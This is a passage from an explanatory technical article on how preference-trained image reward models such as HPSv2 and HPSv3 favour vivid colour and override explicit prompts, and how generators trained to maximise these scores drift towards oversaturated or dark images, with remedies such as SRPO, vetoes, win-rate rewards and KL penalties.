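log( P(1 chosen) / P(2 chosen) ) = a × (difference in saturation) + b × (difference in prompt match) + c × (difference in generator quality)

The number a would measure the effect of saturation between pictures with equal contrast and detail. Adding the square of each picture's saturation would allow for a preference that rises with saturation and then falls. Using only pairs from one generator at one guidance scale would remove the last term.

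### What would count as exaggeration

Researchers can test a scorer for exaggeration by comparing its response to an edit with people's choices between the original and edited versions. If a share p of people choose the edited version, the Bradley-Terry model gives a matching score difference (edited minus original) of log(p / (1 − p)). The scorer exaggerates if its own difference has the same sign but is larger in magnitude, or if its score keeps rising with more colour after people start to like the image less.

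The two faults can occur separately, as these invented figures for one photograph show:

| Chroma, relative to the original | People who choose the edited version | Lead that matches people | Scorer A | Scorer B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 40% | −0.41 | −1.20 | −0.10 |
| 1.2 | 55% | +0.20 | +1.00 | +0.05 |
| 1.8 | 25% | −1.10 | −1.50 | +0.20 |

Scorer A ranks the right version higher every time but overstates how many people share that preference. Scorer B gives its highest score to the garish version, which three-quarters of people reject, even though it responds weakly to colour and might be called the less biased of the two. This fault hardly matters for ranking ordinary photographs, but it matters a great deal to anyone searching for the highest-scoring picture.

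Some scorers may be overconfident about everything, so researchers need to correct for this before calling a large lead a colour bias. If a scorer's leads are twice too large on ordinary pairs, it turns a true 60% preference into 69%, whether the pictures differ in colour or in the number of fingers. Researchers can estimate this factor on ordinary pairs and divide it out. Only what remains is specific to colour. The correction can't fix scorer B, because dividing a score by a positive number doesn't move its peak.

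Milder preferences take more judgements to detect. Distinguishing a 55% preference from an even split takes about 780 independent choices, at the usual 5% significance level and 80% power. Most of the viewer experiments could not provide that many for a single edit, but an online study easily could.

None of the studies discussed here makes the full comparison, but some include part of it. The vivid edit that EditReward's scorer overrated is a clear case of exaggeration, but it is only one example. *Guidance Matters* reports HPSv2 scores of 31.45, 32.23, 32.57 and 32.60 for the prompt "An astronaut riding a horse" at guidance scales of 5.5, 10, 15 and 20. The researchers think the pictures were already getting worse while the score rose. If they are right, HPSv2 kept rising past the point where the pictures were best, but no group of raters confirmed this, and guidance changes more than colour.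 The gains also shrink from 0.78 to 0.34 to 0.03, so the score may have been close to its peak.

HPSv2 could first be tested on Lin and colleagues' photographs without collecting new ratings, because the researchers have published their data. Pleasantness ratings can't be converted directly into choices, but proportions can be compared. For pleasant photographs in the online experiments, about 18% of the gain in ratings from grey to full colour came from the upper half of the saturation range. If, for example, 50% of the gain in HPSv2's scores came from that half, the model would favour strong colour, relative to having any colour at all, more than people do. The unpleasant photographs would be a harder test, since people rated them lower in colour than in grey, while a scorer that favours colour in general would rate them higher in colour.

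## Do the scores change when the prompt asks for muted, blurred or black-and-white images?

The scores do change, but for some reward models the change is too small to lift the requested image above the conventional one. In the largest test discussed here, HPSv3 usually scored the conventional image higher even when the prompt described the other one. PickScore made this mistake in fewer than one pair in six.

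Prompts that ask for muted, blurred or black-and-white images make a useful test because they state what the user wants. If someone asks for a street at night in dim, grainy light, a bright and colourful street is the wrong picture, even if many people would like it more. Testing whether a scorer exaggerates people's preferences requires a survey of those preferences, but this test only requires checking which picture fits the request. A scorer that still ranks the bright street higher has a fixed preference that overrides the prompt. The LAION predictor can't adjust its scores to the prompt because it never receives it.

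### Pairs of prompts and pictures

Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Universal Aesthetic Alignment Narrows Artistic Expression*, the position paper discussed earlier. An earlier version, *Aesthetic Alignment Risks Assimilation* (2025), explains the method. The researchers took 300 random captions from MS-COCO and chose two to four aspects of image quality for each, such as clarity, colour, lighting or emotion. The aspects came from VisionReward, a dataset whose rating guidelines describe a bad result for each aspect. Qwen3-VL-235B, a large vision-language model, then added those descriptions to the caption. For example, a caption about a motorbike resting against a building became a request for a dimly lit scene in muted tones, with the motorbike barely visible in a shadowy corner.

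A generator made one picture from the plain caption (the conventional picture) and one from the rewritten prompt (the requested picture). Each scorer rated both against the rewritten prompt. The generator used a different random seed for each picture, so they could also differ in layout or viewpoint.

The table shows how often, excluding ties, each scorer gave the higher score to the picture that matched the rewritten prompt less well. HPS is the predecessor of HPSv2.

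| Scorer | Chose the worse match |
|---|---|
| HPSv3 | 61.9% |
| HPSv2.1 | 43.5% |
| MPS | 29.4% |
| ImageReward | 23.8% |
| HPS | 16.5% |
| PickScore | 14.9% |
| CLIP-L | 8.7% |
| BLIP-L | 3.5% |

The worse match was not always the conventional picture, because generators sometimes ignored the rewritten prompt. The paper also gives F1 scores, which combine the share of correct picks with the share of requested pictures found. For accuracy A and F1 score F, the share of all pairs in which a scorer correctly chose the requested picture is

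F × (1 − A) / ( 2 × (1 − F) )

This gives 90% for CLIP-L and 36% for HPSv3. The CLIP-L result means the requested picture must have been the right answer in at least 90% of pairs. HPSv3 therefore preferred the conventional picture in about 59% to 64% of the pairs where the requested one was right.

CLIP and BLIP were not trained on human preferences, and their low error rates show that a small network can interpret these unusual prompts. ImageReward allows the closest comparison of a model before and after preference training, since it starts from BLIP, and its error rate is about 20 points higher than BLIP-L's. HPSv3 starts from a different network, so the table can't show how much of its error came from preference training.

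Lim and Gandelsman (2026) came to a similar view of HPSv3 in *Learning Sampling Parameters for Diffusion Models*. They trained a language model to choose a generator's settings and tried HPSv3 as the reward. They report that it favours attractive pictures that don't follow the prompt, and they used an AI judge for their main training instead.

### Did the requested pictures match their prompts?

Guo and colleagues had Qwen3-VL-235B decide which picture in each pair matched the rewritten prompt better. To check its judgments, 18 people each rated ten images from a set of 40. Excluding ties, Qwen agreed with people's rounded average answer 92.3% of the time. Even if Qwen was wrong in the other 7.7% of cases and HPSv3 was right in all of them, HPSv3's accuracy would rise only from 38.1% to 45.8%. However, 40 images are too few to estimate Qwen's error rate precisely.

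The judge had also written the prompts, so it may have been lenient about whether a picture fulfilled them. GPT-5-Chat, a separate AI model, agreed with the judge in 85.3% of pairs, and PickScore agreed in 85.1%. Some of PickScore's errors may therefore be in pairs where it is debatable which picture matches the prompt.

At least one of the judge's decisions looks plainly wrong. In the project's dataset, *aas benchmark 2*, one "requested" picture of a boy swinging a bat is a solid blue rectangle. The judge noted that neither the boy nor the bat was visible, but still selected the rectangle as the better match. HPSv3 surely ranked the two pictures correctly, giving the rectangle −8.0 and the conventional picture 12.5.

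### How far the prompt moves the scores

The dataset also contains each picture's score under the plain caption, which shows how much the rewritten prompt helped. HPSv3 gave the conventional picture of the motorbike 15.6 and the dim one 0.7 under the plain caption, and 11.0 and 9.1 under the prompt that asked for dim light and muted tones. The rewritten prompt removed most of the conventional picture's lead, but HPSv3 still scored it higher. ImageReward reversed the order, giving the dim picture 1.42 and the conventional one 0.56.

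One way to understand this is to treat the score as a sum:

score = match(picture, prompt) + appeal(picture)

Ma and colleagues describe HPSv3 as evaluating match to the prompt, realism and aesthetic appeal together, so a large enough advantage in appeal can outweigh a poor match. If the conventional picture leads by A on appeal, and each picture leads by M on match under its own prompt, then the conventional picture leads by A + M overall under the plain caption. Under the rewritten caption it leads by A − M, so the requested picture scores higher only if M is larger than A.

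These are the average leads over the first 16 pairs in the dataset, leaving out the blue rectangle, with the values of A and M that they imply:

| Scorer | Lead, plain caption | Lead, rewritten prompt | A (appeal) | M (match) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv3 | 9.70 | 2.38 | 6.0 | 3.7 |
| ImageReward | 1.13 | 0.10 | 0.61 | 0.51 |
| HPSv2 | 0.078 | 0.035 | 0.056 | 0.021 |

The scorers use different scales, so only the ratio of A (appeal) to M (match) can be compared between them. A and M are nearly equal for ImageReward, but A is more than twice M for HPSv2. Most people would presumably prefer the conventional picture if the prompt asked for nothing unusual, so a positive A isn't a fault in itself.

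These 15 pairs illustrate the mechanism but aren't representative. HPSv3 and HPSv2 each scored the conventional picture higher in 13 of them, a much larger share than in the full test. The calculation also assumes that both prompts separate the two pictures equally well.

### Blur, darkness and clashing colours

Most rewritten prompts ask for several faults at once, so it is hard to isolate any one. Grouping the same 15 pairs by the aspects behind each prompt gives only a rough idea of which aspects HPSv3's scores respond to least. A pair can appear in several rows.

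| Requested fault | Pairs | HPSv3 lead, plain caption | HPSv3 lead, rewritten prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blur or noise | 4 | 3.5 | 0.6 |
| Flat light without shadows | 4 | 8.4 | 1.1 |
| Small or off-centre subject | 7 | 11.5 | 2.2 |
| Clashing colours | 2 | 8.4 | 2.5 |
| Too dark or overexposed | 4 | 12.3 | 3.2 |
| Negative emotion | 4 | 11.1 | 3.5 |

HPSv3 seems to penalise blur and noise least, but the generator may not have added much of either. In a kitchen image meant to be blurry, the judge found plenty of noise but no blur. The small lead under the plain caption also suggests that these images weren't badly degraded. Requests for darkness and negative emotion left larger leads, but four pairs are far too few to rank the faults reliably.

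A separate test isolates emotion better. Guo and colleagues generated pictures expressing happiness and used Nano Banana, a Google image generator, to make them angry, fearful or sad while trying to keep everything else the same. When the prompt described the negative emotion, HPSv3 gave the matching picture the higher score in 19% of cases for anger, 32% for fear and 44% for sadness. The figures for HPSv2 were 70%, 64% and 88%. HPSv3 evidently favours cheerful faces as well, so its failures in the main test may not all be due to colour, brightness or sharpness.

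### Photographs and paintings

The researchers also scored existing photographs and paintings. A 2026 poster by Guo, Qian and colleagues lists 2,928 real photographs in the test material and reports that HPSv3 preferred clean but wrong pictures by 5.9 points. HPSv3 gave Henri Matisse's *Luxe, Calme et Volupté* 1.73, although the prompt asked for Fauvism, the style of strong, unnatural colour that the painting helped to found. Edvard Munch's *The Scream* got 5.23. Nano Banana's conventional pictures averaged 12.1, with a standard deviation of 2.98, so the Matisse scored about 3.5 standard deviations below that average and the Munch about 2.3.

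The paintings are weaker evidence than the pairs because their prompts differed from those for the generated pictures, and scores aren't reliably comparable across prompts. A fairer test would score the Matisse against a conventional harbour scene, using the same prompt asking for Fauvism for both. Few paintings are more vivid than the Matisse, so its result also suggests that models that favour colour don't favour every kind of colour.

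### Should there be one standard of beauty?

Guo and colleagues argue that following the user's instructions should take priority over general taste. They accept that people's preferences have an average, but say that a scorer trained on it serves an imaginary average person, not the one who wrote the prompt. They also suspect that developers prefer polished pictures because these carry less legal and reputational risk. Their experiments, which measure scores, can't test this.

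Two other works object to the average for different reasons. *We Built a Salon, We Called It Alignment* argues that a scorer trained on Parisian taste in the 1860s would have marked down Édouard Manet's *Olympia*. Its score would have accurately predicted opinion at the time, but not the painting's later standing. *Aesthetic Value and the AI Alignment Problem* (Helliwell, 2024) argues that we don't want AI to share human aesthetic values completely.

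The argument about *Olympia* would require a scorer to predict what people will admire in fifty years. Present-day choices can't show this, so training on them more carefully wouldn't solve the problem. The paired test only requires a scorer to follow an explicit request, which is easier, and PickScore's results show that a scorer trained on human choices can mostly do it.

Scoring images by average taste is easier to defend when the prompt doesn't specify a look. If the prompt is only "a cat on a sofa", the scorer still has to rank the candidates, and what most people would choose is a sensible default. The dispute matters most when the prompt does specify a look and the scorer favours images that don't have it.

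### Fog, old film and documentary scenes

A developer could reply that hardly anyone asks for ugly pictures. If 2% of prompts ask for something ugly and a scorer gets 60% of those wrong, the fault affects only 1.2% of all prompts. The test prompts partly support this reply, since several ask for a scene that looks random or unfinished, which few people would request in those words.

Many ordinary prompts call for weak colour, low contrast or blur without asking for anything ugly. A documentary photograph of a flooded street should probably be grey, a travel poster may need mist, and a family scene in the style of the 1970s needs faded colours. As a hypothetical example, if such prompts made up 15% of the total and the scorer got 60% of them wrong, 9% of all prompts would be affected. The scorer may, however, handle "a foggy harbour" much better than a request for muddy colours.

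People also ask for unpleasant emotions in everyday image requests. Lim and Gandelsman collected 240 requests from the web to represent common uses, and one of their examples is a request for a terrifying YouTube thumbnail. A scorer that rates happy faces above frightened ones would be a poor measure of how well an image meets that request.

Fog shows how a correct picture can have the low-level statistics that a scorer may mark down. A simple model mixes each colour value with the brightness of the fog:

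R′ = tR + (1 − t)F, and likewise for G and B

Here t is the share of light that gets through and F is the brightness of the fog. With t = 0.4 and F = 200, the dull red (200, 100, 100) becomes (200, 160, 160), and its saturation falls from 0.50 to 0.20. If the fog is equally thick everywhere, contrast falls to 40% of its original value. A scorer with a fixed bonus for saturation would give the picture a lower score for looking foggy, so the points for matching the prompt would have to offset that loss.

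Resizing keeps the faded colours of an old photograph but removes most of the fine film grain, which the user also asked for.

Black and white would make a cleaner test than any of these, but the paper doesn't name it among the aspects used to write the prompts. A program can replace R, G and B with the brightness Y in every pixel, which removes the colour but leaves brightness and contrast unchanged. A researcher could then score both versions twice, once for "a photograph of a harbour" and once for "a black-and-white photograph of a harbour". Only the black-and-white version fits the second prompt. If the colour version still scored higher for that prompt, the scorer's bias towards colour would be outweighing the request. Repeating the test on a few hundred photographs would show how often that happens.

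## What happens to a generator trained to raise these scores?

Generators trained on HPSv2 have produced oversaturated pictures while the score kept rising, and a generator trained on UnifiedReward drifted towards unnaturally dark ones. This can happen even if the scorer has no extreme preference, because training can move a generator's pictures well outside the range covered by the scorer's training data, where people's choices no longer constrain the score.

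### How a mild preference becomes an extreme image

The following example is invented. Suppose people like a saturation of 0.6 best, and like a picture less the further it is from 0.6 in either direction. A scorer learns from pairs that differ only in saturation, and every picture in those pairs has a saturation between 0.3 and 0.5. The more saturated picture is always closer to 0.6, so people choose it every time. The simplest scorer that fits these choices is a straight line:

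score = k × saturation

The table compares this score, for k = 10, with people's liking, which is 1 − ((saturation − 0.6)/0.3)².

| Saturation | People's liking | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 0.89 | 5 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 6 |
| 0.7 | 0.89 | 7 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 9 |

The scorer ranks 0.9 highest, although people like it no better than 0.3. An ordinary accuracy test wouldn't reveal this fault, because the scorer predicts every choice correctly on new pairs between 0.3 and 0.5. It would be wrong every time only on pairs above 0.6.

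The steepness of the line doesn't matter much either. With k = 0.1, the picture at 0.9 scores only 0.06 points higher than the one at 0.3, which predicts that 51.5% of people will choose it. This preference looks very mild, but the ranking is the same, and a search for the highest score still finds the same picture.

Clark and colleagues' method trains a generator to raise the score by following its gradient. For a straight-line scorer, the gradient is k everywhere, so the push towards stronger colour doesn't weaken once a picture's saturation passes 0.6. Real scorers aren't straight lines, and their scores may level off or fall at high saturation, but pairs from a narrow range don't determine which.

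### Group-relative training

Another common method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), needs only the scores and not their gradients. For each prompt, the generator makes a group of pictures and the scorer rates them. The program then computes an "advantage" for each picture from its score r:

advantage = (r − mean) / standard deviation

The mean and standard deviation are calculated over the group. Training raises the probability of the generation steps that produced pictures with positive advantages and lowers it for the steps that produced pictures with negative advantages.

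Suppose four pictures score 0.300, 0.301, 0.302 and 0.303. The mean is 0.3015 and the standard deviation is 0.00112, so the advantages are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Four pictures that score 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 have a mean of 0.45 and a standard deviation of 0.112, which gives the same advantages, so training treats the two groups alike. If these scores went straight into the Bradley-Terry formula, however, the best picture would beat the worst in 50.1% of comparisons in the first group and 57.4% in the second.

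In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) call this an "illusory advantage" and blame it for reward hacking. They argue that dividing by a tiny standard deviation inflates trivial gaps between scores, so the gradient grows in proportion to 1 / standard deviation. This is slightly misleading, because the gaps are already small when the standard deviation is tiny. After the division, the average squared advantage is 1 in every group, so trivial differences get as much influence as important ones, but not more.

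Even with equal influence, trivial score differences can do harm if they always favour the same kind of picture. Random differences largely cancel, because they favour a vivid picture for one prompt and a muted one for the next. But if, late in training, all the pictures for "a cat on a sofa" show both correctly and the most saturated one scores highest by 0.001, training pushes towards saturation as strongly as it once pushed towards drawing the sofa. This could explain why pictures often improve first and deteriorate later, but confirming it would require measuring saturation within the groups.

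### Too vivid under one scorer, too dark under another

To compare rewards, Wang and colleagues trained FLUX.1-dev with GRPO on 5,000 prompts, generating eight images per prompt. With HPSv2 as the reward, the score kept rising, but image quality began to collapse at about step 160 and the images became severely oversaturated. With UnifiedReward, the score also rose while the images gradually became unnaturally dark.

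These descriptions rest on example pictures, not on measured saturation or brightness. A developer looking at the average scores could easily miss the problem. In the table, UniGenBench is the paper's own test, in which the AI model Gemini 2.5 Pro judges whether pictures contain what 600 prompts describe. The last two rows show results for remedies discussed below.

| Reward used in training | UniGenBench | PickScore | ImageReward | Aesthetic predictor |
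|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original generator) | 61.30 | 22.42 | 1.27 | 6.13 |
| HPSv2 | 58.77 | 22.62 | 1.34 | 6.20 |
| HPSv2 + CLIP | 61.81 | 22.61 | 1.30 | 6.25 |
| UnifiedReward | 63.62 | 22.88 | 1.38 | 6.31 |
| UnifiedReward, as win rates | 64.32 | 22.91 | 1.39 | 6.35 |
| Pairwise judge | 69.46 | 23.02 | 1.44 | 6.52 |

Wang and colleagues use PickScore, ImageReward and the aesthetic predictor as independent checks, since none was used as a training reward. The HPSv2-trained version scored higher than the original on all three, although its pictures tended to be oversaturated. Only its result on the test of content got worse. Agreement among several scorers is therefore weak evidence that a generator has improved.

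*Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* found the same tendency in a different kind of generator, Janus-Pro, which builds a picture piece by piece instead of refining noise. After training on the Human Preference Score (HPS), Janus-Pro produced striking colours and vivid backgrounds that often looked oversaturated and unrealistic. The evidence on colour again comes from looking at examples. The evaluation scores began to collapse soon after 1,200 steps.

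The dark pictures show that training on human preferences does not always make images more vivid. The direction of the change depends on the scorer, and some scorers may have hardly any effect. Ba and colleagues, for example, found that training on ImageReward changed almost nothing.

### More training data, worse pictures

Reward hacking can occur even when the scorer rates pictures only before training. Yuan and colleagues used HPSv2 once to pick the best and worst candidates, and trained BrushNet and FLUX.1 Fill on those fixed pairs. They then increased either the number of candidates per prompt or the number of training pairs.

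The HPSv2-trained generators generally scored higher on the LAION predictor, ImageReward, HPSv2 and PickScore as either number grew, but their GPT-4 ratings fell markedly in the later stages. The paper plots these results without listing the values, so it is hard to say how large the fall was.

More candidates can make the problem worse by making the pairs more extreme. Under the earlier example's assumptions, the best- and worst-scored of 16 candidates differ in saturation by about 0.7 standard deviations on average, compared with 0.4 for four candidates. The generator therefore learns from a clearer contrast in colour as well as in quality.

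GPT-4's falling ratings don't prove that people would have liked the pictures less. GPT-4 agreed with volunteers only slightly more often than HPSv2 did, and it may have its own biases. Its disagreement with the four models whose scores kept rising is still informative, because those models have largely the same origins and may share the same faults.

The effect also depends on the generator's starting point. With the paper's default settings, training on HPSv2's choices raised GPT-4's rating of FLUX.1 Fill on BrushBench from 83.9 to 84.7, the best result for any scorer. It raised BrushNet's rating only from 79.4 to 79.9, well short of the result with PickScore's choices. Yuan and colleagues attribute the difference to FLUX.1 Fill producing plain pictures and BrushNet vivid ones. In the invented example, a push towards colour can improve a generator that starts at a saturation of 0.4 but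 can only worsen one that starts at 0.6.

### Higher scores, lower human ratings

Shen and colleagues trained FLUX.1-dev on HPSv2.1 in five ways and had people judge the results. Ten trained annotators and three experts took part, and five annotators evaluated each of 500 prompts. They rated the pictures as excellent, good, pass or fail for match to the prompt, realism, detail and aesthetics. The table shows the average HPSv2.1 score, computed on 3,200 prompts, and the share of "excellent" ratings.

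| Training method | HPSv2.1 | Realism | Aesthetics | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.289 | 8.2% | 9.8% | 5.3% |
| ReFL | 0.298 | 5.5% | 6.6% | 3.1% |
| DanceGRPO | 0.297 | 5.3% | 8.5% | 3.7% |
| DRaFT-LV | 0.296 | 8.3% | 9.7% | 4.7% |
| Direct-Align | 0.294 | 5.9% | 8.7% | 3.9% |
| SRPO | 0.289 | 38.9% | 40.5% | 29.4% |

ReFL and DRaFT-LV pass the gradient of the score back through a late stage of generation. DanceGRPO is a form of GRPO, and Direct-Align and SRPO are the paper's own methods. Every method except SRPO raised the HPSv2.1 score and lowered the share of excellent overall ratings. DanceGRPO, for example, raised the score from 0.289 to 0.297, while the share of excellent ratings fell from 5.3% to 3.7%. SRPO left the score at 0.289 and raised the share of excellent ratings to 29.4%.

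The fall under DanceGRPO could be partly chance. The difference of 1.6 percentage points would be about 2.7 standard errors if each version received 2,500 independent ratings, five for each prompt. But five people looking at the same picture don't give independent ratings. If the ratings were equivalent to only 500 independent ones per version, the difference would be about 1.2 standard errors, which isn't convincing on its own. The pattern across four methods is stronger evidence than any single method's result, though all four were compared with the same untrained pictures. SRPO's gain is far too large to be chance under either assumption.

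A more serious limitation is that SRPO's developers ran the study, wrote its criteria and implemented ReFL and DRaFT-LV themselves. They also trained SRPO for realism, which was one of the criteria. An independent group might find a smaller gain.

These ratings also did not isolate the effect of colour. Shen and colleagues fault DanceGRPO's pictures for excessive gloss and bright outlines along edges. The outlines resemble oversharpening, so edges and surfaces may have contributed as much as saturation to the loss of realism.

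### Subtracting the score for an unwanted look

SRPO stands for semantic relative preference optimisation. It scores each picture twice, with two versions of the same prompt, and trains on the difference:

reward = r(picture, prompt with wanted words) − r(picture, prompt with unwanted words)

The wanted words might be "realistic photo" and the unwanted ones "CG render". If the score is the sum of a match to the prompt and a fixed appeal, as in the earlier analysis of muted and blurred pictures, the appeal appears in both terms and cancels, along with any colour bonus that doesn't depend on the prompt.

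Suppose, using invented figures, that a vivid picture scores 9 with the wanted words and 8 with the unwanted ones, while a natural-looking picture scores 7 and 3. Ordinary training favours the vivid picture, by 9 to 7, but SRPO subtracts the second score from the first and so favours the natural-looking one, by 4 to 1. A scorer that strongly favours colour can therefore still provide a useful reward.

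The main evidence that the subtraction helps is the comparison with Direct-Align, the method SRPO builds on, which lets training reach the early, noisy stages of generation. With the same scorer and original generator, Direct-Align alone had an overall "excellent" rate of 3.9%, and SRPO had 29.4%. Asking for realism in the prompt doesn't seem to explain the difference. Shen and colleagues added realism words to 200 photographic prompts for the original generator and report that SRPO's pictures were still clearly better.

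Subtraction can also cancel things worth keeping. Both prompts mention the cat and the sofa, so a picture without the sofa loses points in both terms, and the difference may barely change. The paper offers a variant that avoids this:

reward = r2 + k(r1 − r2)

Here r1 is the score with the wanted words and r2 is the score with the unwanted ones. The formula keeps one full copy of the ordinary score, which rewards the sofa but also includes the colour bonus. A larger k makes the bonus relatively less important without removing it. In practice, SRPO seems to have little effect on content, since its GenEval score was 0.665, compared with 0.678 for the original generator.

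The method also depends on how the scorer responds to the chosen words. It worked best with "painting", the most frequent style word in HPSv2's training prompts. "Cyberpunk" is rarer there, and training with it produced grid-like patterns and human ratings mostly comparable to the original's. A bias may also differ between the two prompts. If HPSv2.1 associates vivid colour with "CG render", the subtraction turns its bonus for colour into a penalty, even in an image of a carnival.

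An aesthetic predictor doesn't take a prompt, so the two-prompt difference is always zero. Shen and colleagues instead subtract the score of a slightly noisy copy of the picture. They report that this reduces reward hacking, but their only evidence is example pictures.

### Mixing scorers

A more familiar remedy is to add a second reward that counteracts the first. Wang and colleagues summed HPSv2 and CLIP scores, which reduced the oversaturation but didn't eliminate it. Janus-Pro's images also remained oversaturated when the training reward combined HPS with Grounding DINO, which detects whether the requested objects are present.

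Shen and colleagues object that mixing changes how strongly each scorer pushes without correcting the direction. A simple sum shows when they are right. If one scorer adds 10 points per unit of saturation and the other subtracts 6, the total still rises by 4, so the highest score still goes to the most saturated picture. Suppose instead that the second scorer's penalty grows with saturation:

total = 10s − 8s²

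This total peaks at s = 0.625, close to the 0.6 that people prefer in the invented example. Mixing can therefore work, but the second scorer must penalise garish pictures much more than moderately colourful ones. An object detector is unlikely to do this as long as the objects remain recognisable.

The second reward can instead target a specific fault. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* adds a vision-language model that estimates whether a picture is free of visible defects such as extra limbs. On WISE, a benchmark for image generators, adding this reward raised the realism score of the HPS-trained Janus-Pro from 0.452 to 0.576 but lowered its aesthetic score from 0.612 to 0.547. HPS training alone had already raised realism from 0.355 to 0.452, even though the resulting pictures were described as unrealistic, so the benchmark may measure something other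 than natural colour.

The best human evidence for combined rewards comes from *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*. Its developers trained FLUX.2-dev, a newer generator, on a preference scorer together with AI-checked lists of what each prompt requires or rules out. They also gave some versions a veto. If a detector finds a known fault, the picture loses any positive preference reward, but a picture without the fault earns nothing extra:

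preference reward after veto = z − v × max(z, 0)

Here z is the standardised preference score, and v is 1 if a detector finds a fault and 0 otherwise. A faulty picture with z = 1.5 gets 0, while one with z = −1 keeps its −1. Simply adding the detectors' verdicts to the reward worked less well. With the developers' own preference scorer, pictures from that version beat the original generator's in 52.6% of comparisons judged by Gemini 3.5 Flash, compared with 63.5% for the version with the veto.

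In blind votes by users of the Arena leaderboard, the final version scored 69 points higher than the original, which corresponds to winning about 60% of direct comparisons. The published margins of error imply an uncertainty of about 19 points in that difference. The version trained on the preference scorer alone won only 50.7% of the AI-judged comparisons.

This result is about overall quality, not colour. The developers reviewed 205 failures from the version trained without vetoes and found two recurring kinds of reward hacking, garbled text and unwanted photorealism. They did not list oversaturation. The random changes to brightness, contrast and saturation in the scorer's training may have prevented it, but the published comparisons don't include a scorer trained without those changes.

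### Averaging ranks instead of scores

Adding scores on different scales lets the scorer with the largest numbers dominate. The Ensemble of Yuan and colleagues avoids this by averaging the ranks from nine scorers. With the default settings, GPT-4 ranked the Ensemble-trained version second on BrushBench for both generators, behind PickScore for BrushNet and behind HPSv2 for FLUX.1 Fill. But a developer using the Ensemble wouldn't have to know in advance which scorer suits the generator. The Ensemble also held up better than HPSv2 as the amount of training data grew.

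Averaging works best when the scorers' faults differ. If six of the nine rank the more vivid of two otherwise equal pictures first and three rank it second, its average rank is 1.33 and the muted picture's is 1.67. The vivid picture therefore wins every such pair, despite the minority's rankings.

Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that the Ensemble still suffers from reward hacking, and they propose a calibrated version, CaEN. For each scorer, it computes the share of the other candidates that a picture beats, then averages these shares. This gives the same order as the average ranks if there are no ties. The important change is in the loss:

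loss = (target gap − learned gap)²

The target gap is the difference between the winner's and loser's average shares. The learned gap measures how much more the generator has improved on the winner than on the loser, relative to the original generator. The usual preference loss keeps falling as the learned gap grows, so training always favours a wider gap. But the squared loss starts to rise once the learned gap exceeds its target.

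GPT-4 rated the trained BrushNet 83.1 with the ordinary Ensemble and 83.7 with CaEN. FLUX.1 Fill's rating rose from 87.6 to 88.5. BrushNet's gain of 0.6 may be noise, because repeated ratings of the ordinary Ensemble version had a standard deviation of 0.9. Yuan and colleagues also found that CaEN amplified biases that the scorers share. To offset this, they gave more weight to two scorers that measure how well an image matches its text.

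### Judging pictures in pairs

The remedy in *Pref-GRPO* is to replace the scores with the results of direct comparisons. A vision-language model compares every pair of pictures in the group, and each picture's reward is its win rate:

win rate = number of pictures it beats / (group size − 1)

The program divides win rates by their standard deviation, as it does scores. This removes the extra spread that Wang and colleagues argue makes win rates give a more reliable advantage than scores. With four pictures in a clear order, the win rates are 0, 0.33, 0.67 and 1, and the advantages are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, the same as those from the scores 0.300 to 0.303.

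Win rates do reduce the influence of outliers. If one of eight pictures scores far above seven nearly equal ones, its advantage under ordinary scoring approaches √7, or about 2.65. If the eight win rates follow a clear order, the best picture's advantage is only 1.53, however large its lead. A garish picture with an exceptionally high score would therefore affect the generator's training less. This could explain the greater stability, but the paper doesn't test it.

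A control experiment kept UnifiedReward as the scorer but converted its scores into win rates. The example pictures darkened much less, which suggests that the way training used the scores was part of the problem. But the conversion raised the UniGenBench result by only 0.7 points, from 63.62 to 64.32. The remaining 5.1 points of *Pref-GRPO*'s gain came with the switch to a different judge.

Pairwise judging is practical for groups of eight pictures, where it increased the time spent on rewards from 3 to 7 seconds per training step. It also tolerated some errors: the generator scored 67.92 on UniGenBench when the researchers reversed 10% of the judgements at random.

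However, random errors are easier to tolerate than consistent ones. A judge that learned from the pairs in the invented example would choose a saturation of 0.9 over 0.6 every time, so the garish picture would have the higher win rate, just as it had the higher score. The results also include no human comparison of the trained generators' pictures. Wang and colleagues had people check Gemini's verdicts, but only on whether pictures contained what the prompts asked for.

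### Staying close to the original generator

All the remedies so far change the reward. Developers can also penalise the generator for moving away from its original version, usually with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ:

objective = average reward − β × KL(trained generator, original generator)

A larger β keeps the trained generator closer to the original. In theory, the best possible generator under this objective makes each picture with probability proportional to

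original probability × exp(reward / β)

Suppose the original generator's pictures have an average saturation of 0.4 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and follow a normal distribution. With the straight-line score from the first example and k = 10, the trained generator's average saturation would be

0.4 + 0.1/β

The average is 0.5 for β = 1, 0.6 for β = 0.5 and 0.9 for β = 0.2. So the penalty can stop the generator at the saturation people like best, but only if someone chooses the right β, because the formula doesn't show which saturation that is. A strong penalty also limits improvements people would welcome, such as better hands.

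There is little direct evidence on whether a KL penalty prevents oversaturation. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* notes that Flow-GRPO, which Wang and colleagues used for their HPSv2 and UnifiedReward runs, uses a KL penalty to limit reward hacking. Shen and colleagues write that GRPO often needs one. Wang and colleagues include the penalty in their printed objective, but they don't give its weight, β, in their list of training settings. If the penalty was active, it was too weak to prevent oversaturation in those runs. None of these studies compares the colours produced at several values of β.

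A more selective approach penalises only unwanted changes. In the work on FLUX.2-dev, some vetoes compare the trained generator's picture with the original generator's picture for the same prompt. The detector can then check, for instance, whether a picture meant as a cartoon has moved towards photorealism. A similar veto could compare the average saturation of the two pictures, which would need only a pixel calculation, but it should not apply when the prompt asks for vivid colour.

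Developers can also reduce the effect after training. Clark and colleagues trained small add-on matrices, known as LoRA weights, and left the original weights unchanged:

weights in use = original weights + α × trained change

At α = 0 the generator is the original, at α = 1 it is fully trained, and values in between give intermediate pictures. Without training again, a developer could generate each picture at several values of α and ask people which version they prefer. The FLUX.2-dev work averaged the changes from two runs, one with vetoes and one without. With Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge, the combined version won 66.0% of comparisons with the original, slightly more than the 64.2% and 63.5% of the separate runs.

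## How do colour and detail distort comparisons between generators?

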